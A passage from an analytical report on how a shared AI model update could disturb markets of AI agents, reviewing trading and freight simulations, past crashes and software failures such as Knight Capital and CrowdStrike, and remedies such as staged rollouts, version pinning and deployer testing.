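If one trader in eight is confused, this chance falls from 70 to 65 percent, and the price still tends to rise towards 100. At *s* = 0.5, purchases and sales are equally likely and the trades carry no information. If an update confused more than half of the traders and whoever sets the price kept treating purchases as good news, the price would tend to move away from the true value.

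*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with the newer GPT-4o in markets of 20 identical agents. Over 30 rounds, the agents traded an asset with a true value of 14. Prices typically differed from this value by 0.9 when the agents used GPT-4o and by 5.1 when they used GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 agents created a bubble that did not burst.

Henning and colleagues did not switch models during a run. If a provider had replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o in the middle of the bubble, all 20 agents would have held an asset priced well above what GPT-4o agents usually pay, and they would probably have tried to sell it to one another at the same time. An update to a better model could thus cause a crash, even though that model would have prevented the bubble if the agents had used it from the start. Mixing models did not reliably prevent bubbles. When Henning and colleagues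 put six models in one market, with four agents on each, one of three runs still produced a bubble.

### Kohli's market of advised investors

Kohli simulated a stock market in which agents manage the savings of many clients. The agents follow fixed rules rather than calling a language model. Each agent's forecast combines an influence common to all providers, one specific to its provider and one specific to its client. Kohli set the strength of the common influence using Ross and colleagues' estimate, so the two studies are not independent evidence that different providers' models agree.

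The agents trade 20 large U.S. stocks, with underlying returns resampled from 1990 to 2022. An automated risk check runs every day. Half of the agents cut their holdings when volatility exceeds a target, and 30 percent of agents halve theirs after a loss of more than 15 percent. The effect of the agents' orders on a price grows with the square root of the backlog of orders that other investors have not yet absorbed. The backlog shrinks by 5 percent a day. A fall in prices can set off more risk checks, which lead to more selling.

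Kohli measured how far the agents pushed down the whole market in the worst 1 percent of five-day periods. The fall was at least 1.41 percent if agents managed 5 percent of the market, and at least 2.16 percent if they managed 15 percent.

The number of providers had almost no effect on this figure and did not predict the falls in 240 simulated economies with randomly chosen settings. Forecasts mostly lead an agent to sell one stock and buy another, which leaves the market as a whole roughly unchanged. Market-wide selling came from the risk checks, which respond to losses and volatility regardless of which model an agent uses. This selling was 1.5 to 1.9 times as severe as in a market where the same forecasts and rules applied only at staggered monthly reviews.

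When agents acted strongly on their forecasts, concentration even seemed to reduce the fall, which was 1.44 percent with a single provider and 2.05 percent with fully independent forecasts. The square-root rule explains how this can happen. Suppose risk checks trigger the sale of one unit each of stocks A and B. If no other orders are waiting, each price falls by √1 = 1, and so does the average. Now suppose agents on a shared model have already bought nine units of A and sold nine of B, which moved the prices by +3 and −3. The same risk-check sales change the backlogs to +8 and −10 and the price moves to +2.83 and −3.16, so the average falls by only 0.17.

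When Kohli made prices respond in direct proportion to orders, this advantage became too small to distinguish from zero, so it is a poor reason to want a dominant provider.

Kohli also argues that shared forecasts crowd agents into the same individual stocks, but this effect appears small in the simulations. Large movements of single stocks relative to the market grew from 3.27 to 4.45 percent when agents acted more strongly on their forecasts. Dividing those agents equally among ten providers reduced the movements by only about 5 percent, with a margin of error of 3 points.

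### One provider's error

In the provider-error experiment, by contrast, prices fell further when the provider served a larger share of the agents. Five days of unfounded pessimism in one provider's forecasts lowered prices by up to 19 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) if it served 10 percent of the agents, 67 if it served 40 percent, and 105 if it served 80 percent. Kohli measured each decline against an identical economy without the error and averaged only four runs.

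Having more providers also creates more chances for error. If every provider made one such error a year, ten equal providers would cause ten declines of 19 basis points, or 190 in total. The market with a dominant provider would have one decline of 105 basis points and four of about 20 or less. The more diverse market would have more disturbance overall but no large shock, unless several errors coincided. It would be safer if harm begins only above a threshold, as in the forecast-sharing market, but not if small losses add up.

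Kohli's experiment is the closest available approximation of a faulty update. All of one provider's agents change in the same direction at the same time while the other agents' models stay the same, and Kohli compares different shares of affected agents. In Ross and colleagues' market, by contrast, the false comments reached every agent.

The resemblance is still limited because Kohli did not replace any model. The error is also the same for all of the provider's agents, so the simulation ignores differences in their prompts and pinned versions.

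The error also lasts only five days, which is too short to affect all of the provider's agents. An agent acts on a new forecast only after a conversation with its client. On a day without price movement, 10 percent of clients start a conversation, so the error would reach 41 percent of the agents over five such days. Conversations become more frequent when prices move, but the error would still not reach some agents. A lasting update would reach them too, so it could cause a deeper decline.

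Kohli's price rule can also be used to estimate the effect of a lasting change. Suppose agents manage 5 percent of the market, one provider serves 80 percent of them, and its new version lowers the proportion of stocks in each portfolio from 60 to 55 percent. The affected agents sell one twelfth of their stocks. This is about 0.33 percent of the market, or 84 percent of a normal day's trading in Kohli's calibration. If they all sell on one day and a typical stock moves by 2 percent a day, prices fall by

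2% × √0.84 ≈ 1.8%.

With a provider that serves 10 percent of the agents, the fall would be about 0.65 percent.

In both cases, prices regain half of their fall within 27 trading days as other investors absorb the backlog, even though the agents never buy the stocks back. Prices in this model always recover. The simulation can estimate how far an update would push prices, but it can't show whether the update would end a convention, because the model has no second equilibrium where the market could stay.

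### A freight market that corrects a shared preference

In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a market in which 50 shippers chose among 20 trucking companies for 30 days. Each shipper was controlled by a language model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For each load, the shipper ranked three carriers, and the load went to the highest-ranked one with room. Carriers raised their prices when demand exceeded their capacity, so shippers paid more when too many of them chose the same carrier.

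On the first day, between 14 and 37 of the 50 shippers put the same carrier first, although an average carrier could handle only about three loads. When the researchers kept the carrier list fixed, models from all three providers favored the same carrier.

Shippers' first choices became less concentrated over the month. The three most popular carriers received 79 percent of first choices on the first day and 42 percent by the end of the month. Random choice would have given them 18 percent. In one run, the favorite carrier's price reached the maximum by day 13 and its share of first choices fell from 74 to about 12 percent. Full carriers turned shippers away, which gave unrated newcomers their first customers. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices respond more slowly, demand took longer to spread across carriers but ended up about as dispersed. Capacity limits were therefore the main reason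 demand spread.

As a result, the average price shippers paid rose from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit of freight, and their surplus, the value of the service minus its cost, fell by half. Much of the initial rush disappeared when the platform showed how much capacity each carrier had left.

Splitting the shippers among the three providers lowered the final share of the top three carriers only from 46 to 41 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The choice of model mattered more. When shippers could choose among all 20 carriers, the top three ended up with 51 percent of first choices if every shipper used Google's model and no more than 31 percent if every shipper used Anthropic's. A vendor that moved all its customers from Anthropic's model to Google's could make the market much more concentrated.

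An update that gave agents a new favorite carrier would probably start another rush, which would fade over days or weeks. As in the congestion game, agents that were not updated can offset the shift by moving away. Here they would not need to know about the update, because they would see the higher prices.

All the shippers had the same prompt except for a stated priority, such as low cost or reliability. Ezaki and colleagues therefore treat the agreement on the first day as an upper bound. They also call for tests with later versions of the models, which would show whether an update changes the favorite.

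### Why the studies disagree about concentration

| Study | What the agents share | Can their actions move prices? | Effect of provider concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, scenarios | Similar reasoning across models | No | A shared provider made no detectable difference |
| Ross and colleagues, market | One model and the same comments | Yes | Not tested |
| Song | Retrieved documents | No | Not tested |
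| Hansen and Lee | One model, but separate signals | Yes | Not tested |
| Kohli, normal trading | Forecasts and risk rules | Yes | No increase in market-wide selling |
| Kohli, provider error | A false forecast from one provider | Yes | Large |
| Ezaki and colleagues | A favorite carrier | Yes | No clear effect |

Differences in the source of the shared behavior explain much of the disagreement. Using a mix of providers offers little protection if all their models treat the same false report as true or choose the same carrier, but it limits how many agents one provider's mistake can affect. An update usually comes from one provider, so Kohli's error experiment is a better guide to its effects than the studies that found no role for concentration.

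An update that makes agents more cautious about all stocks would lower the overall market, while one that only leads them to move money between stocks could leave it unchanged.

The remaining difference is feedback. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, derive a multiplier for market losses,

1/(1 − *r*).

Here *r* grows with the proportion of investors who use AI, the correlation between their signals, and how much their predictions change the asset values they predict. If predictions don't change those values, *r* is zero, and correlated signals make prices more volatile without amplifying losses. Meng and Chen put *r* between 0.15 and 0.35 for U.S. institutional investors. At 0.35, an initial loss of 10 percent would grow to about 15 percent. Their estimate of *r* is uncertain, partly because they infer AI use from how similar investors' holdings have become,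 and that similarity can have other causes.

Kohli's market also has feedback, but it comes from risk checks that work the same way on every model. This assumption largely explains why concentration did not increase market-wide selling. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the language model determines whether an agent sells as prices fall. If real agents also leave that decision to the model, a provider's share would affect both the size of the initial fall and how much it grows. One update could then change how all agents on that model respond to falling prices, which cannot happen under Kohli's fixed rules.

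### No simulation replaces a model in a running market

*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, notes a lack of studies on how large numbers of agents affect markets. In existing simulations, each agent keeps the same model or rules throughout. None of the simulations includes a staged rollout, pinned versions or a rollback.

A simulation that starts each run with the new model already in place leaves out the transition, which may be the most disruptive part. After a real update, agents still hold the positions the old version built up. If the new version favors different holdings, the agents could all trade on the same day to adjust their portfolios. A market might therefore work well with either version and still fall sharply during the switch.

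To show that a market survives when one agent changes model versions but not when all agents sharing a model change together, researchers would have to simulate both cases with the same two model versions and starting positions. No published simulation appears to have done this.

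## Past episodes in automated finance and software, and how well they fit

Accidents are the closest evidence of what a sudden shared change does, because no simulation has replaced a model while a market was running. Three market crashes involved traders who followed similar rules, held similar positions or relied on the same few buyers. Two other failures began when a company changed its software. None of the five involved a language model.

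### October 1987: many investors with one selling rule

Between the close on October 13, 1987 and the close on October 19, the Dow Jones index of large U.S. companies fell 31 percent. It lost 22.6 percent on the last day alone. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) concluded that poor trade figures and a tax bill started the decline. A strategy called portfolio insurance then made it much worse.

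Portfolio insurance was a rule for limiting losses. A computer model calculated what share of a portfolio, such as a pension fund's, should be in stocks at each level of the market, and that share fell as prices fell. After a 10 percent decline, a typical model called for selling more than 20 percent of the portfolio. Several firms offered the service, and by October 1987 it covered $60 to $90 billion of stocks, after growing more than fourfold that year.

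By the evening of Friday, October 16, the market had fallen by about 10 percent. Under their models, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could work out that more selling was coming, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices. On Monday, the insurers sold about $6 billion of stocks and index futures, which are contracts whose value follows a stock index. Arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold the underlying stocks, which moved the selling pressure from the futures market to the stock exchange.

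The growth of portfolio insurance could have made the market unstable even though its trading rule never changed. The economist Hayne Leland, whose firm was the largest portfolio insurer, notes that a 1 percent fall in prices could require an insurer to sell 2 percent of its assets (Leland (2011), *Leverage, Forced Asset Sales, and Market Stability*). Suppose every $1 billion of sales lowers prices by 0.5 percent. With $75 billion insured, a 1 percent fall leads to $1.5 billion of sales, which lower prices by another 0.75 percent and trigger further sales. The total decline is four times the initial one. With a quarter as much insured, it is about 1.2 times the initial one.

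A shared update could give many agents the same rule of selling when prices fall, all overnight. Before the 1987 crash, investors adopted such a rule one by one over several years, and a fall in prices then made them all sell. The episode is therefore good evidence about agents that already respond alike, but only indirect evidence about agents that start to respond alike.

Regulators and the main futures exchange disagreed about how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash, as Carlson recounts in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (2007). Each placed less blame on the market it ran or regulated. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates stock trading, thought portfolio insurance had made selling faster and more concentrated and had discouraged buyers, who could not tell how much more selling was coming. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where most of the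 futures traded, called it one of many sources of selling. The acting head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, said the trading data did not fit the theory of a downward spiral.

Another objection, from McGraw Hill's textbook supplement *Two mysterious crashes*, is that prices fell around the world, although portfolio insurance was common only in the United States. But much of the decline abroad may have been a reaction to the U.S. crash. According to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, Tokyo fell by 2.5 percent before U.S. trading opened on Monday and by nearly 15 percent after it closed.

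It is harder to explain how $6 billion of sales could matter so much in a market worth about $3.5 trillion. Leland calculates that, in standard models, selling that share of all stocks would lower prices by only about 0.012 percent. Those models assume that buyers already know what stocks are worth. In *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (Gennotte and Leland, 1990), investors also learn from prices. When prices fall, they suspect that someone has bad news and hold back from buying, so a small amount of selling can cause a crash.

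In one example from that model, the same sales move the price almost 99 percent less if buyers know that the sellers have no private information. Leland compares this with the Japanese government's sale, a year after the crash, of more than $24 billion of shares in the telephone company NTT in one day. The price hardly moved, because everyone knew that the sale was part of a privatization. The comparison is imperfect because the government announced its sale in advance, which gave buyers time to raise money.

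The same reasoning suggests that a silent update would disturb prices more than an announced one. If investors knew that a new model version had made its agents more cautious, they would have less reason to read those agents' sales as bad news about companies. But the announcement would have to describe the effect on trading, which the provider may not know. It might also attract traders who sell ahead of the agents, as some sold ahead of the insurers in 1987. The agents would be easier to predict than the insurers were, because anyone can pay to use the same model and test it.

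People also applied the rule only partially during the crash. Leland reports that the insurers wanted to sell almost three times as much on Monday as they did. The trader at his own firm remarked that placing all of the model's orders would send the futures market to zero, and was advised to hold back. Agents trading without supervision might not have shown this restraint.

The decline ended on Tuesday. Before the opening, the Federal Reserve promised to supply the financial system with cash, and companies announced that they would buy back their own shares. Around midday, two Chicago exchanges suspended trading in index options and futures. Stocks then rose but fell again when the futures market reopened. This fits the view that selling pressure reached stocks through futures, but so much else happened that day that the halt's own effect is uncertain.

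### August 2007: funds that held the same stocks

In the week of August 6, 2007, many funds that chose stocks by computer suffered record losses. These funds typically bought stocks that their models rated cheap and shorted those rated expensive, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. A fund with equal amounts of both should be largely protected against a fall in the whole market. Khandani and Lo quote Goldman Sachs's finance chief as describing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed the usual bell curve, even one such day would not be expected in the lifetime of the universe. The funds had evidently left something out of their risk estimates, most likely how many rivals held the same positions.

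*What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) proposes that at least one large fund had to close its positions quickly, possibly because a lender demanded more collateral. Its sales lowered the prices of stocks that similar funds owned, and its purchases raised the prices of stocks they had shorted, so those funds lost money on both sides. Some then reached their own loss limits and had to close their positions too, which caused further losses.

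Khandani and Lo (2011) later narrowed down the timing by simulating funds that chose stocks by five common criteria, such as a low price relative to a company's assets. The simulated funds showed signs of trouble from July until the end of the year. Khandani and Lo also simulated a trader who buys what others are rushing to sell and holds it briefly. This strategy lost money in the week of August 6 but was profitable before and after, which suggests that real traders of this kind had withdrawn. The simulations point to a first wave of selling on August 1, between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on August 6, from the opening until 1 p.m.

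Khandani and Lo inferred the sales indirectly, from the performance of imitation portfolios. They did not see the funds' own trades, so they could not identify the first seller. Their explanation still fits the pattern better than a shared software fault would, because the funds belonged to competing firms that ran their own programs.

Similar holdings could turn a survivable change into a crash. In a simple example, ten funds each hold $1 billion of the same stocks, and each must sell everything if its holdings lose more than 3 percent. Each $1 billion sold lowers prices by 2 percent. If one fund sells, the others lose 2 percent and keep their stocks. If an update makes two funds sell on the same day, the other eight lose 4 percent and must sell too.

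In this example, funds that never used the updated model would still lose money, even if they had pinned an old version, because the losses spread through prices. A rollback would stop the first two funds from selling more, but it would not return the money that the other eight had lost. In August 2007, one fund's sales may have been enough to set off the losses, so the episode does not show that the market could have withstood a change by a single firm.

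### May 2010: one large order and too few buyers

On May 6, 2010, U.S. stock and futures prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. A joint CFTC and SEC report traced the Flash Crash to an investment company that wanted to protect its stocks against a decline. At 2:32 p.m., its program began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (a type of stock index future) worth about $4.1 billion. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the report at length and analyze every trade in these contracts on that day and the three days before.

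The program was designed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It would sell 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 were traded, and 4,500 after a minute in which 50,000 were traded. Such a rule uses heavy trading as a sign that there are plenty of buyers, but volume also rises when worried traders pass the same contracts back and forth. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes.

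By 2:45 p.m., the waiting offers to buy E-mini contracts covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number that morning. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, during which traders could still enter or cancel orders. Prices stabilized when trading resumed, and by 3:08 p.m. the E-mini was close to its earlier level. Meanwhile, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 p.m. prices.

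CME Group, which owns the exchange, disputed the importance of the order. Its *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report* (2010) points out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of that day's volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while the program was running, and describes the sales as a legitimate hedge in a market that was already falling. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton also wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was no single culprit, but that the order put an already nervous market into shock.

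Comparing the order with daily volume understates the risk it posed, because most of that volume came from traders who bought and sold again within the day. The number of contracts these traders were willing to hold mattered more. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these intermediaries' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts in the four days. The order was more than 12 times as large, so longer-term investors had to buy most of it, and they needed time or a much lower price. Kyle and Obizhaeva studied five crashes, including those of 1987 and 2010, measuring time by the pace of trading instead of by the clock. They also conclude that seemingly small imbalances can cause large falls.

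One trader was enough to set off this crash, so it is a poor example of a market that can survive a change by any single participant. A shared update could still cause a similar crash. Suppose an update makes 100 agents sell 750 contracts each within a few minutes. The intermediaries could easily absorb one such order, which is an eighth of the most they were willing to hold, but together the orders amount to the same 75,000 contracts. A limit on the size of each firm's orders would not stop them, because none is unusually large.

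The example also shows why the updated share *s* needs careful measurement in a financial market. Counting agents gives a pension fund's agent the same weight as one that manages a few thousand dollars. To estimate the effect on prices, it is better to compare how much the updated agents would trade with how much the remaining traders could absorb.

Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the fastest traders did not change their strategy. The researchers identified these high-frequency traders from their behavior on May 3 to 5, then compared, second by second, how the traders' holdings moved with prices before and during the crash. The relationship stayed the same for the high-frequency traders but changed for the slower intermediaries, whom the study calls Market Makers.

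Their method would be useful for studying a real update. An agent that suddenly sells may have a new strategy, or it may be reacting to lower prices with the same strategy. Comparing its response to similar price movements before and after the update helps separate the two. Researchers would need market data that identifies each account, as the CFTC's did, and a record of which model version each account used.

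### August 2012: a faulty update at one firm

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10 percent of trading in U.S. listed stocks. On August 1, 2012, a mistake in a software update made it buy and sell shares that nobody had ordered. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened.

To prepare for the launch of a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors, Knight's programmers wrote new code and reused an old yes-or-no marker to show which orders belonged to the program. The same marker had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and it did not retest Power Peg afterward.

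Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. When the exchange's program started on August 1, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly. On the eighth, the marker switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because it no longer registered when customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million.

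The staged installation did not reveal the problem because the marked orders arrived only once the exchange's program had begun. A staged model update could likewise miss a change that appears only when prices fall fast. Before the market opened that morning, Knight's system also sent staff 97 emails with the words "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on this warning.

In its first attempt at a rollback, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Power Peg was still on those servers too, and incoming orders still carried the marker, so the seven servers began to malfunction as well.

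A provider that restores an old model could cause a milder version of this problem. By then, some deployers may have rewritten their agents' prompts to suit the new model, and the agents' memories will contain records of deals that the new model made. Nobody will have tested the old model with these prompts and memories.

Knight's errors strongly affected individual stocks, including 37 in which its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by over 10 percent. They put less net pressure on the market as a whole, because Knight bought some stocks and sold others. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and owing about $3.15 billion in 74 others, a difference of $0.35 billion, or about 5 percent of the two positions combined. The seller in the Flash Crash had a smaller total position, but all of it pushed prices down.

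This fits the earlier point that an update which only moves money between stocks can leave the overall market almost unchanged. Of these cases, Knight is also the clearest example of a market surviving a drastic change at one firm. The SEC describes other traders getting better or worse prices but does not report that they adopted new strategies in response. The SEC's account therefore cannot show what would have happened if ten brokers had installed the same faulty code.

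### July 2024: one vendor's update on millions of machines

The CrowdStrike failure of July 19, 2024, reached many firms at once. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside a computer's operating system, and it frequently sends customers small files that help the software recognize new attacks. One of these files contained an error that made Windows machines crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled about 8.5 million machines. Banks, hospitals and airlines had to stop some services.

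The computers that crashed after CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024 were less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. The damage was large because CrowdStrike's customers included many big organizations that run essential services.

Many customers had chosen to stay one or two versions behind on CrowdStrike's main program so that others would encounter any faults first. This precaution resembles pinning. But the setting did not cover the small files, so these customers received the faulty one too. Pinning a model version likewise does not protect an agent from a change on the provider's servers, as in the August 2025 incident with Claude Sonnet 4.

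Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but most of those that had already crashed could not stay on long enough to download a correction. Technicians had to fix many of them by hand, and Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days. A hosted AI model would be easier to restore, since the provider can change it on its own servers, but undoing what the agents had done in the meantime would take longer.

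The more important difference is that CrowdStrike's update stopped machines from working instead of changing their decisions, so firms noticed within minutes. If an update makes purchasing agents hold out for a third round of bargaining, every agent still works, and their owners may take weeks to see a pattern. An outage at a model provider would more closely resemble the CrowdStrike failure. If many of the agents that normally offer to buy in a financial market used that provider, the outage could resemble the moment in the Flash Crash when most offers to buy had disappeared.

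### How the episodes compare with a shared model update

| Episode | Shared component | Simultaneity | Change in strategy | Feedback through prices | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model update | Base model | Same day, for agents that get it automatically | Yes, at many firms | Possible | Provider can restore the model, but not always the old behavior |
| Portfolio insurance, 1987 | Selling rule | Over several days | No, prices triggered an existing rule | Likely strong, but disputed | Investors could suspend the rule |
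| Quantitative funds, 2007 | Similar holdings | Over hours and days | Mostly forced sales | Strong | Funds that had sold kept their losses |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | The same limited pool of buyers | Within minutes | Among slower intermediaries, not the fastest traders | Strong | Most prices recovered within the hour |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | One firm's order software | Immediate, on one server at first | Yes, by accident, at one firm | Little sign of it | First rollback made it worse |
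| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Security software | Within 78 minutes | No, machines stopped working | None | File withdrawn quickly, machines repaired slowly |

In none of the table's episodes did one company's update give many firms' software a new strategy. Knight's software acquired new behavior only at Knight, while CrowdStrike's update reached thousands of organizations but gave their machines no new way to trade or bargain. An AI model update that combined new behavior with wide reach would not necessarily cause a disaster, because the change may be much smaller than either fault. Its effects may also differ from one agent to the next, whereas CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed each machine in the same way.

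The three crashes are more useful for estimating what happens after many agents have changed. They suggest that agents can harm others through prices, including others that run different software, and that the damage depends on how quickly new buyers arrive. However, all three involved selling, and a fallen price can recover as soon as enough buyers return. A bargaining convention has no equivalent to these buyers, so if agents have stopped settling in the second round because they expect others to hold out, an outsider with plenty of money cannot easily change that expectation.

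Some software vendors' blogs describe market crashes in 2026 that identical AI agents supposedly caused. Without confirmation from a regulator, an exchange or a major news organization, these accounts are not good evidence that the crashes happened.

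## Tested remedies and what financial authorities are doing

In most past episodes, people intervened after the damage had begun, by halting trading or withdrawing a faulty file. A provider or deployer could act earlier by slowing or testing an update, and changes to the market could help it absorb one. Kohli used a simulation to compare several ways of protecting a market. But no published study appears to have tested any remedy against a real model update in a market of agents, so the case for most of them is theoretical.

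### Staged rollouts

A provider that moves its customers to a new version in batches can stop if the early batches go wrong. In the forecast-sharing market, cooperation survives when 10 of the 100 agents change but can end when 25 do, so a provider that starts with 10 has time to reverse the update.

But updating customers in batches mixes agents that follow different conventions, which is when coordination fails most often. Suppose agents meet at random, one provider serves the whole market, and its new version follows a different convention from the old one. If the provider moves a quarter of its customers each week, 31 percent of deals fail over the four weeks. If it pilots the new version on 10 percent of customers for a week and then moves everyone else at once, 4.5 percent fail over the same period.

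A short pilot therefore looks like a reasonable compromise, but its results are easy to misread.

| Game and change | In a 10 percent pilot | After everyone has updated |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, new version plays safe | Updated agents earn 3 instead of 4, and the others go on sharing | Everyone earns 3 |
| Convention, new version follows the other one | Updated agents fail in about 90% of their deals | No deals fail |
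| Congestion, new version always picks carrier A | Average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.495 | Average payoff is 0 |

A provider that relied only on the pilot would reject the change of convention, which is harmless once complete, and release the congestion update, which is disastrous. A pilot can also miss behavior that appears only in unusual conditions, as happened with Knight Capital's staged installation.

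A provider could reduce the mixing problem by forming batches by market instead of choosing customers at random. For example, all packaging agents would update one week and all freight agents the next. Few agents would then deal with a partner on another version, and a bad update would reach one market before the rest. But the provider would have to know what its customers' agents do and whom they deal with, and it often doesn't. Each market would also still include some agents on pinned versions or other providers' models. Members of the first market might reasonably object to testing the update for all the others.

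### Pinned versions

Pinning lets a deployer decide when its agent changes, until the provider retires the old version. Whether this protects a market depends on how many deployers do it. Take the 40 agents that share a model in the forecast-sharing market, where 25 changed agents are enough to end cooperation, and suppose that the new version makes agents play safe:

- If nobody pins, all 40 change on release day and cooperation ends.
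- If 20 pin, 20 agents change on release day and 20 on the day the old version is retired. Cooperation survives both days, provided that the owners in the first group have corrected their agents in the meantime.
- If all 40 pin and wait, nothing happens on release day, and all 40 change on retirement day.

Cooperation survives if between 16 and 24 of the 40 agents pin their model version. The usual advice to pin in production is sound for each deployer, but if everyone follows it and waits until the deadline to update, they will all still update together, only later.

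The later date is still an improvement because the provider announces it, so deployers can test the new version first. Giving customers different retirement dates would also help in the stag hunt, but for a convention it would bring back the mixed population.

Pinning also has a drawback: the deployer goes without the new version's improvements. If the provider has fixed a weakness that lets a counterparty manipulate the agent, the pinned agent still has that weakness. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, made a similar point about ordinary software in *Agents of change* (2026). When a company releases a patch and its customers are slow to install it, attackers can study the patch to find the weakness it repairs.

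Financial firms are also expected to validate their models before use. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, point out that this validation goes out of date when a provider changes the base model, even if the firm has changed nothing. They propose a live inventory of a firm's agents that regularly checks the provider's interface for a new model version. An agent that loses its validated status cannot run, and neither can any agent that depends on its output. In their simulation of 17 agents, one agent's failure stopped the 6 agents downstream of it and left the other 10 running.

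Stopping agents when their model's version changes, until someone has tested them again, contains the problem within one firm but could worsen it across many. If 50 firms did this and a provider released a new version, agents at all 50 might stop on the same day. In a financial market, those could include many of the agents that normally offer to buy. Checking for a new version would probably also miss changes that a provider makes under an existing name.

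### Tests by deployers

Chishti and colleagues propose that deployers treat a model update like any other change to their software and block it until it passes their own tests. The deployer writes down what the agent must do, groups the tests by type of risk and sets a pass mark for each group, because a better overall score can hide a failure in one area. In their example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95 percent of its database tests, format every structured output correctly and produce no security violations.

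The researchers tested the idea on seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts. Database and authentication functions stayed stable across models, but structured outputs varied considerably. For instance, one model wrapped its output in an extra layer of data, and another answered in JavaScript instead of Python. The trial shows that such tests can catch real differences, but not how reliably, because the researchers entered the prompts by hand and chose the pass marks by intuition.

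Small tests can give the wrong result because the models' answers vary. Suppose a packaging firm requires its agent to settle by the second round in at least 19 of 20 test negotiations. An agent that settles that early 95 percent of the time would fail this test 26 percent of the time. If an update lowered its rate to 85 percent, it would still pass 18 percent of the time. With 200 negotiations and a pass mark of 180, the chance of either mistake falls to about 3 percent or less, at ten times the cost.

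For a shared update, the larger limitation is that each deployer tests only its own agent. This is good enough in the stag hunt, because every deployer that blocks a harmful version also helps the others, but it can mislead in the convention game. If most of the market has already moved to a new way of quoting delivery, an agent that passes all the old tests will fail in most of its deals. The tests should therefore include counterparties on the new version. Customers that all get the same tests from one vendor will also tend to accept or reject an update together.

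### Tests on a population of agents

A provider could instead test a new version on a group of interacting agents before release. It would repeat the test with different shares of the agents updated, because a market can work well when none or all of them are updated (*s* = 0 or *s* = 1) and badly in between. With tables of responses like those Flint and colleagues built for the naming game, testing simple choices would take little computation, but real negotiations would need far more model calls.

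Nobody is ideally placed to run such a test. The provider has the new version early but lacks its customers' prompts and memories, and it may not have access to rival models configured as their owners use them. Each deployer knows only its own agent. A vendor that sells negotiating agents to much of one industry knows the most, including the agents' instructions, the records of past deals and often both sides of the market. It would also lose the most from a bad update.

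### Kohli's comparison of remedies

The most systematic evidence comes from Kohli's simulated stock market, where agents managed 5 percent of the market, with AI providers' consumer market shares as the starting point. Kohli measured tail liquidation, the market-wide fall that the agents cause in the worst 1 percent of five-day periods. Kohli tested each remedy with the same stock returns, clients and forecasts as the market without it, so differences come from the remedy, not luck.

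The remedies work as follows:

- **Provider diversification** divides the agents equally among three or ten providers.
- **Personal forecasts** give more weight to each client's circumstances. These account for 40 percent of the variation in forecasts at the start.
- **Noise** adds an independent random error to each agent's forecast.
- **Staged execution** spreads each trade over several days. It has nothing to do with the staged rollout of a model.
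- **Varied risk rules** give agents different volatility targets, loss limits and ways of measuring risk.
- **A participation limit** caps the agents' combined trading in a stock market day once it passes a trigger, with both set as a share of normal volume.

| Remedy | Change in tail liquidation (%) | Change in client welfare (basis points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | +0.2 ± 5 | +3 ± 22 |
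| Three equal providers | +2 ± 5 | +4 ± 15 |
| Personal forecasts, 60% | +3 ± 3 | +16 ± 14 |
| Personal forecasts, 80% | +6 ± 3 | +41 ± 13 |
| Noise, half the usual variation in forecasts | 0 ± 3 | −38 ± 18 |
| Noise, equal to the usual variation | +3 ± 4 | −87 ± 15 |
| Noise, twice the usual variation | +12 ± 4 | −226 ± 26 |
| Trades spread over 2 days | −10 ± 8 | +36 ± 26 |
| Trades spread over 5 days | −24 ± 6 | +40 ± 13 |
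| Trades spread over 10 days | −36 ± 10 | +54 ± 53 |
| Varied risk rules, half strength | −43 ± 17 | −16 ± 69 |
| Varied risk rules, full strength | −52 ± 6 | −2 ± 28 |
| Limit, trigger 30% and cap 15% | −27 ± 9 | −3 ± 27 |
| Limit, trigger 20% and cap 10% | −35 ± 4 | 0 ± 21 |
| Limit, trigger 10% and cap 5% | −59 ± 8 | +58 ± 112 |
| Combination: 5 days, full-strength varied rules, 20/10 limit | −63 ± 4 | +36 ± 34 |
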